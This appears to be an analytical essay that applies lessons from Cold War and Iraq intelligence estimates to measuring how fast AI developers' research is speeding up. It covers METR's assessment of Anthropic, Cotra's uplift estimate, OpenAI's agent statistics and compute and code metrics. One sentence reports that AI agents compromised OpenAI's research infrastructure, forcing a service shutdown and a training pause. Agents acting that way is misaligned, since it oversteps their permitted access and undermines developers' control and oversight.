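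Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on working analysts. One group, just trained in ACH, used it to assign probabilities to several hypotheses. A second group from the same cohort did the task without training or a set method. The ACH group was slightly less accurate. Its probabilities were also less coherent, meaning they did more to violate rules of probability, such as the requirement that the chances of all the possibilities add up to 100 percent.

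In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how analysts used the information in the same experiment, in which they had randomly assigned 50 analysts to groups. Those using ACH were less likely to take account of base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before any specific evidence comes in.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) encourages analysts to ignore base rates. Suppose one in ten chemical plants makes weapons and the rest make fertilizer, and an analyst sees a feature that is three times as common at weapons plants as at fertilizer plants. The chance that this plant makes weapons is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent. An ACH table based on that feature alone would rank weapons first, because it leaves out the base rate of one in ten.

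This was one small experiment on an artificial problem, so it can't show that ACH never helps. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests gave people evidence they could assume was accurate, which real analysts never have. But ACH may also work poorly with real evidence, because it treats items one at a time. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, report the criticism that this discourages analysts from noticing when items depend on each other. An analyst would then count two reports from one informer as separate evidence, much like the supposedly independent sources on Iraq.

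Training in probability has better support. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* analyzes a US government forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Training in probabilistic reasoning and working in teams were among the main predictors of accuracy. But each event's outcome had to be known before the tournament ended, so the result may not apply to a program that stays hidden for ten years.

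### Outside review and new collection

An outside reviewer can question assumptions that insiders no longer notice, but Team B showed that one-sided reviewers may add their own. A diligent reviewer without an agenda can also fail. Before his speech to the United Nations in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell spent several days closely questioning intelligence officials about the evidence on Iraq but did not find the main errors. Jervis remarks that if Powell hadn't questioned them, critics would have said that doing so would have exposed the errors.

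Reviewers also tend to defer to specialists. Davis writes that before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the chairman of the warning committee twice called in the CIA's Middle East experts because he feared an attack. Both times he accepted their view that war was unlikely, since they had studied the region for years and he had only recently begun reading about it closely.

Collecting new intelligence has the best record in the Cold War cases. U-2 photographs cast doubt on high estimates of Soviet bomber numbers, and satellites did more to end belief in the missile gap than any argument about method. No trial has compared new collection with structured techniques or outside review, so this ranking rests on a few famous cases and shares their weaknesses. More information helps only if it bears on the disputed point. Photographs of launchers in 1964 couldn't show how many the Soviets would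 want in 1970, and Heuer's horse-race handicappers became more confident with extra data but no more accurate. A study of an AI developer by outsiders would combine review with new collection if they had access to its staff and records and could choose what to examine.

Analysts also have to let new evidence change their minds. In the last month before the 2003 war, Iraq finally cooperated with inspectors, who found no weapons programs, yet neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered its estimate. Jervis suspects that the Americans had stopped working seriously on the question because they knew the war would come anyway.

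Evidence of the coming 1973 Arab-Israeli war arrived in time, but analysts kept waiting for more. A supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts told Davis a decade later that they had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for a second, then a third, and by the time they saw the third the war had begun. If they had written down in advance how far each sign should move their estimate, the delay would have been harder to justify.

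## Research speed inside AI developers and how it is measured

Analysts settled most of the argument about Soviet missiles by counting launchers in satellite photographs, but the speed of research at an AI developer can't be photographed. People who argue about it also often mean different things. An engineer might finish a task in a fifth of the time it used to take while her company's models improve only slightly faster than before, and an outsider could truthfully cite either fact as the speed of research.

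### Four meanings of research speed

The simplest measure is the time AI saves on a task. Suppose a researcher now writes in one hour the code that used to take her five. If coding took up 40 percent of her week and AI helps with nothing else, the same work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 weeks, so she is about 1.5 times as fast overall. That figure can still be misleading, because she may also produce charts and side experiments that she wouldn't have bothered to make by hand. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called the speedup on current work a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does.

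Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, at an uplift of four, Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI help but technical staff who did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. This speedup is worth more than having four times as many people, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

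The rate of algorithmic improvement is how quickly researchers find ways to get the same results from less computing power. Anthropic has sometimes called these discoveries "compute multipliers", since halving the computing power a result requires has the same effect as doubling the size of the computer.

Capability progress is the rate at which a developer's models improve on a stated measure, such as points per year on an index of test scores. A developer can raise this rate by training models with more computing power, even if no researcher works any faster.

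Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, connects these quantities in a loop. Better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. A gain in labor can shrink as it passes through the loop, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford would still have needed years to make its material.

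### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, has made the most direct attempt to measure research speed from inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is a high-access assessment, meaning that the developer gave an outside body access to its staff and internal data.

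Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR made its estimate at Anthropic's invitation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

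According to a passage from the assessment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw internal records that included figures on the main stages of training and the computing power each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, so it could see an unreleased model's scores but could not test the model freely.

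Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

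METR's assessment is still the best available check on outside estimates. METR saw scores that outsiders don't have, could question the people who did the work, and was not paid. But the public has to trust the most important part without seeing the evidence, as Congress did when the CIA lowered its bomber figures without revealing the U-2 photographs.

### The benchmark index

METR's main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The research group Epoch AI devised the original index to solve this problem by combining many benchmarks. Fitting a statistical model to the results gives each AI model a score for ability and each benchmark a score for difficulty. Two AI models that never took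 the same test can then be placed on one scale, as long as results from other models link their tests. The size of a point is arbitrary, so METR compared growth rates.

It compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports the results:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
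| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The blogger dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and, in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

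The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects the uncertainty in the ratio if METR's method was right. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the ratio depends on the method, and at its lower end Anthropic has hardly sped up. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Understated early figures would exaggerate the growth since then, but a difference in tuning would be no reason to doubt that Anthropic had sped up.

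*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, besides using the index, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private risk report. Anthropic had told the public that the factor was below two. The 1.97 figure supports the estimate of about two, but it is only partly independent of the index because it also comes from Anthropic's records.

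The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Success on these tasks can overstate how useful a model is. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would not accept roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that evaluators are also having more trouble measuring the skills that matter for AI research. A model could therefore be improving faster or slower at messy research work than at the tasks in the index.

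The results so far also fit more than one pattern. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus line. dprkay found that a single jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, matched the scores quite well. A company benefits from a jump only once, so forecasts depend on how much of the improvement came from the jump and how much from faster growth. From the public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that the internal models rule this out, and that adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders without METR's access would probably have found less acceleration.

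### How much of the speedup is due to AI

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size. Anthropic will have met it when capability progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible reason for the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

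METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. It thought other causes had probably influenced the early speedup in late 2025.

If AI supplied 80 percent of the extra speed when Anthropic's pace doubled, it multiplied that pace by 1.8. If it supplied 80 percent of the doubling in proportional terms, the factor is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.7.

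After METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a page of short posts. He pointed out that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much with the research. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 could come from the same improvement in training, made later.

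Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which also agrees with METR's view of late 2025. The disagreement is over what has kept the pace high since. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's growth stayed at its new rate after 2024, so a lasting speedup does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. METR may well have better reasons for its 80 percent figure, but Anthropic redacted them.

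Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than 50 percent of the speedup. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, which would then account for some of the speedup. METR's finding about training compute does not directly refute this argument, because a company can run more experiments without using more computing power to train its main models. But Davidson believes that only labor has grown faster than before, and a company's incentive to do something is weak evidence that it did it, just as the Soviets' incentive to build bombers was weak evidence of how many they would build.

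Part of this dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, those computers should count as part of AI's effect when estimating how fast the company would move without AI. They should be counted separately when asking whether a limit on research computing would slow the company, and Tadepalli is mainly interested in such limits.

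### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

METR's figure of about two refers to capability progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worked backward from that figure to estimate researcher uplift and got a much larger number, perhaps ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

She starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers that researchers have found. Imagine a company whose models used to gain 10 points a year, 5 from larger training runs and 5 from better algorithms. If it now gains 20 points and larger runs still supply only 5, algorithms must supply 15, three times as many as before. More generally,

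speedup in algorithms = 1 + (A − 1)/s

where A is the factor by which AI has sped up capability progress and s is the share of the old progress that came from algorithms. The formula assumes that each doubling of effective computing power adds the same number of points. When A is 2, a share of one half gives 3 and a share of two thirds gives 2.5, which matches Cotra's "~2.5-3x". She then widens her range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

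Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

rate of algorithmic improvement = constant × labor^0.5 × experiment computing^0.5

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than it would have without AI, labor has to be multiplied by the square of the speedup. Anthropic would need four to nine times the labor to improve algorithms two to three times as fast.

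The answer depends on how well labor can stand in for experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula, in which Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals one. With equal weights, and with labor L and experiment computing K both set to one for a company without AI help, the speed of algorithmic improvement is

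(0.5 × K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows the labor needed under different assumptions when K is held at one. The second row keeps the Cobb-Douglas form but uses the weights from Tadepalli's article, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing, which he takes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt.

| Assumption | Labor needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Labor needed for 3 times as fast |
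|---|---|---|
| Cotra's equal weights (σ = 1) | 4 | 9 |
| Labor weighted 0.55 (σ = 1) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Labor replaces experiments easily (σ = 2) | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Labor replaces experiments less easily (σ = 0.8) | 4.6 | 13.7 |
| Labor replaces experiments poorly (σ = 0.5) | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

In the last row, even unlimited labor could not quite double the rate, because researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for results. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out such strong bottlenecks, since Anthropic has already roughly doubled its speed. He adds that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the company later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Davidson's inference also requires that labor caused the speedup. If nostalgebraist or Tadepalli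 is right, the speedup is much weaker evidence against the bottlenecks in the last row.

Cotra's remaining assumption is that ideas get harder to find. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so it needs ever more labor to keep the new pace. She does not give a rate in her main argument, but an example shows how this effect can bring the total to about ten. Suppose research effort had to grow by 50 percent a year to sustain the old pace, and algorithms have now improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. That is fifteen months of progress at the old pace, nine months more than there would otherwise have been. The original factor of 2.5 for research effort must therefore be multiplied by 1.5^0.75, or 1.36. With equal weights, the labor needed is (2.5 × 1.36)², or about 11.5 times what it would be without AI. After a full year at the faster pace,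 it would be about 21 times.

Cotra calls her figure of ten very uncertain, and much of the uncertainty comes from the number she starts with. METR would not have been surprised if capability progress had risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase and algorithms supplied half the old progress, these factors imply uplifts of about 2 and 18, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In July, Kwa (2026) concluded from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced only that the uplift was above two, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

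Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about twelve. This is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Greenblatt had also thought an earlier staff figure of four was very unlikely to be the true uplift. Cotra's calculation is loose enough that reports of five or fifteen would also have seemed to agree with it.

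## Human working methods assumed for automated AI research

Any estimate of research speed depends on assumptions about how the research is done. Most outsiders have only done research with other people, so they may picture an AI developer as a laboratory of people who do one job at a time during office hours. AI agents now do much of the work. These are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors.

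An observer who assumes that automated AI research follows human working methods is mirror imaging. Writers who have pointed out such mistakes about AI research don't use the term, so using it here extends a concept from Cold War intelligence. The observer's analogy between agents and people is sound only as far as both work under the same constraints.

### OpenAI's reports on its own research

OpenAI published two accounts of its research in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on September 6 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on November 18. In the first, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were using agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. In January they had used agents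 mainly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August they were using them more for every kind of work, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output. People set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a model.

Over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

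For the November report, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, which could raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring from 20 to 60 percent, the overall success rate would rise from 36 to 57 percent. A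 shift that large in seven months would be surprising, and the models did improve over that time, so the agents probably got better too, though the figures can't show by how much.

Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes the company describing humans as "still central to AI development".

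### Where the picture of a human laboratory misleads

An observer who assumes that researchers do one job at a time will badly underestimate how fast a company can test many separate ideas, but not how fast it can follow one idea through. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Suppose a researcher has five experiments that each take a day. If they are independent, five agents can finish them in one day, given enough computing power. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, they take five days no matter how many agents she has.

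Agents can also run outside office hours. A 40-hour job covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week, and the investor Tunguz (2026) compares software development with agents to a 24-hour factory. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the work happens at night. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, which could mean two agents running around the clock or six running through one office day. An agent that gets stuck at midnight may have to wait for someone to arrive. If a researcher left ten tasks of four to eight human hours running overnight, at October's success rate she would find three or four of them properly finished in the morning. Counting only office hours therefore makes an estimate too low, but by less than you would expect from the number of extra hours.

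Measuring agents in workdays invites a different mistake. People may treat an agent's day as equal to a person's, which makes research look faster than it is. In September OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) turned this into "more than three days of research output" for each day of human research. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure measures how long the agents ran and doesn't count discoveries or successful experiments.

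A laboratory that relies on human researchers can grow only as fast as it hires and trains them, while an AI developer can start another agent whenever it has spare computing power. EconoTimes reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Few employers could expand a research staff that much in a month. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, but observers who forecast progress from headcount will still tend to underestimate it.

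OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. If a team would do as well with 60 percent of its people and the agents as with all its people and no agents, it values the agents as if they multiplied its staff by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. That is far below the tenfold researcher uplift that Cotra inferred for Anthropic, though answers to a hypothetical question at another company are weak evidence against her estimate. The answers also suggest that researchers value a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their headcount.

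Failed attempts delay human researchers more than AI agents, which can try many ideas at once. If each idea has a one in ten chance of working and takes a week to try, a researcher who tries them one after another needs ten weeks on average to find one that works. Ten agents trying ten of them in the same week have a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, chance of at least one success. A human laboratory would reject most of these unlikely ideas in advance, and an observer may assume that an AI developer does too.

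Trying everything is useful only if someone can easily tell which attempt worked. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of best guesses about the field as of early April, estimates that when success is easy to check, agents can often complete tasks that would take the best human experts months, because they can keep trying and see what fails. They had made much less progress on tasks that are very hard to check. An observer who assumes human working methods therefore makes a large error about tasks that are easy to check and a small one about tasks that are very hard to check.

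Some failures seriously disrupt research whether humans or AI agents cause them. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

Assumptions about coordination are the hardest of these to judge. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to explain things to each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. Agents seem to have reduced the need for such explanations at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents have their own coordination problems, though. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, an agent that divides a job among other agents often gives them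 overly specific instructions based on guesses, and a large group of agents can settle on a false conclusion, such as that a task is impossible. Adding one person helped substantially, even someone who knew little about the project. An observer could therefore overestimate or underestimate the difficulty by assuming that a thousand agents would get in each other's way as much as a thousand employees would.

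### Speeding up part of the work

If agents take over a fraction f of the work and do it k times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. Suppose agents do 60 percent of a project ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed. The project now takes 0.4 + 0.06, or 0.46, of its former time, so it goes 2.2 times faster.

The researchers could then write their plans in a form that agents can follow, build automatic tests for results they used to inspect by eye, and let agents watch the training runs. If this reorganization raises the agents' share to 90 percent, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09, or 0.19, of its former time, which makes it 5.3 times as fast.

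| Agents' share of the work | Speedup if agents are ten times as fast | Speedup if agents take no time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

If agents do a fixed 60 percent of the work, even infinitely fast agents can't make it go more than 2.5 times as fast. An observer who assumes that people will keep dividing up the work as they always have will treat 2.5 as the limit, although reorganization alone could more than double the speed without any improvement in the agents. Analysts made a similar mistake when they judged Iraq's calutrons by how calutrons performed in World War II and overlooked the time that modern controls would save between batches.

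An agents' share of 60 percent is enough to double the speed, so the share can matter well before it nears 100 percent. In May METR criticized Anthropic's argument about this risk because it didn't account for the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

People who reorganize their work around AI can also overestimate how much it helps them. A researcher might work 40 hours a week, 24 of them on tasks that agents can do ten times faster. With agents, the same work takes 2.4 + 16 = 18.4 hours, leaving 21.6 hours free. If she fills those hours with more tasks that agents speed up tenfold, the extra tasks would have taken 216 hours by hand. She could then truthfully say that her new week's work would take 256 hours without AI, or 6.4 times as long. That exaggerates her gain, because she wouldn't have done the extra tasks by hand.

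*My picture of the present in AI* describes this effect at OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimates that staff there would have needed 3 to 20 times as long to do their current work without AI, but that AI was only as valuable to them as doing engineering 1.6 times faster. It adds that the resulting code was often sloppier and that there was more of it that nobody fully understood.

### Limits that agents leave in place

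Someone who distrusts the human analogy may overcorrect and imagine that agents remove every limit. Mowshowitz wrote in November that there were no clear bottlenecks to further acceleration, though he allows that some could still appear. He also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's Claude models lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year.

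By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the measure relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. Even if Claude led all of the work, people would still supervise it. Companies are likely to hand over the easiest work first, which is a reason to expect the share to level off, although six months of data is too little to predict when.

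Computing power for experiments is the limit with the best evidence. On August 7 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. They seem to have had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. It also noted that its computing power had grown a lot since 2025, which may partly explain the record number of experiments each researcher was running by August.

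Because of this limit and the work that agents don't speed up, *My picture of the present in AI* put the overall speedup in AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 in April, even though engineering went 1.6 times as fast. One set of assumptions gives about the same answer. If faster engineering makes all research labor 1.5 times as productive, and labor and experiments count equally, algorithms improve √1.5, or about 1.225, times as fast. If algorithms supply 70 percent of progress and the rest doesn't speed up, overall progress is 1 + 0.7 × 0.225, or about 1.16, times as fast.

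People still choose most of the problems, but this limit may be weakening. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. A few interviews can't establish a trend, but an observer who treats human judgment as a permanent limit assumes something the staff have begun to doubt.

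Checking agents' work can use up much of the time they save. In the example above, agents did 90 percent of a project ten times faster. If people then spend a tenth of the project's original time checking that work, the project takes 29 percent of its original time, and the speedup falls from 5.3 to 3.4. OpenAI ran into this problem in October, when it released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, but confirming that a change to training will improve the next model may take a large and expensive experiment.

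### Judging staff by the public models

Outsiders also project their own experience with AI onto a developer's employees. Someone who watches a public model fail at a hard programming task may conclude that the staff get little from AI either. But the staff may be using a better, unreleased model, and they can run far more of it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That figure is loose, but OpenAI's own reports also show a large difference. The median OpenAI researcher's use in October was more than 100 times that of a person who spends $20 a day on agents. At the 90th percentile, it was about 1,000 times as much, worth $23,000 a day.

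In April, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the best public models could succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human a little over an hour. Its guess for the best internal models was nearly two hours. Relying on old experience, like relying on public models, leads people to underestimate current AI. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but companies have long since replaced the models it tested.

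Projection can also make estimates too high. An outsider may be impressed when an agent builds a small program from scratch, but employees often work on large existing systems, and agents do worse on typical engineering tasks inside AI companies than on benchmarks. A company's staff may also lack the best tools. *My picture of the present in AI* raised the possibility that Anthropic's public models were more useful for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones, in which case some outsiders were gaining more from AI than OpenAI's researchers were.

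When a company releases a model, outsiders can find out what its staff were using some time earlier. The faster research moves, the more they miss in the meantime. At Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 index points a year, a model that staff get three months before the public is about 7 points ahead of the public model it will replace. At the earlier rate of 15 points a year, the same delay would have meant a gap of less than 4 points.

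## Computing power, code and staff taken as measures of research speed

Outsiders who can't test a developer's unreleased models can still count some of what goes into them. Chips, money and staff measure capacity, but output also depends on several unknown factors, as it did at Soviet bomber plants. Code is closer to a product, but a research company writes most of its code as a means of learning something.

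| What outsiders count | What they would still need to know |
|---|---|
| Chips and electric power | How much goes to research, to training and to customers; how busy experiments keep the chips; how much each experiment teaches |
| Spending | The price of computing; how much of the money bought research; when the research will pay off |
| Staff | How many do research; how much computing power each has; how far AI multiplies their work |
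| Code | Whether it is as good and as compact as before; whether anyone needed it; how much of research is coding |

### Chips, spending and staff

A company may use far more or far fewer chips than it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while SpaceX rents some of its own to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers use, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Its estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 has a wide range, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Worldwide chip sales are an even rougher guide to what the leading developers use, since Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably goes elsewhere.

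OpenAI has disclosed its total electric power for three years running, so its case shows how far the measures can diverge. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew 4.5-fold during 2025, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to 1.74 million. But OpenAI also gained customers, and the share of its computing spending that went to research and training fell from about 74 percent in 2024 (about $5 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for serving users) to roughly half in 2025. If those shares applied to the chips at each year's end, computing for research and training grew 4.5 × 0.50/0.74, or about threefold. If computing for experiments also tripled while labor stayed the same, the equal-weight formula that Cotra used implies that algorithms improved √3, or about 1.7, times as fast.

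These shares are rough because the 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and because Epoch AI had to guess how many years one of the research costs covered.

Observers also judge developers by the size of their largest training runs, which can mislead because those runs can shrink while total spending on computing grows. GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training was rising toward a projected $9 billion. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of such spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that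 the companies never released. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer calculations.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gave outsiders better figures. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's spending plans, which are evidence of the capacity it hopes to have but little evidence of how fast its research is moving now.

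Staff numbers are easier to find but harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, though a posting shows only that a company wants to hire someone. If AI takes over research work, a company may need fewer researchers. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that people may become more valuable as long as some essential work still needs them, so headcount could rise until automation is nearly complete.

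### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports how much code the company's engineers merge, or add to its shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, but that figure included scripts and experimental code.

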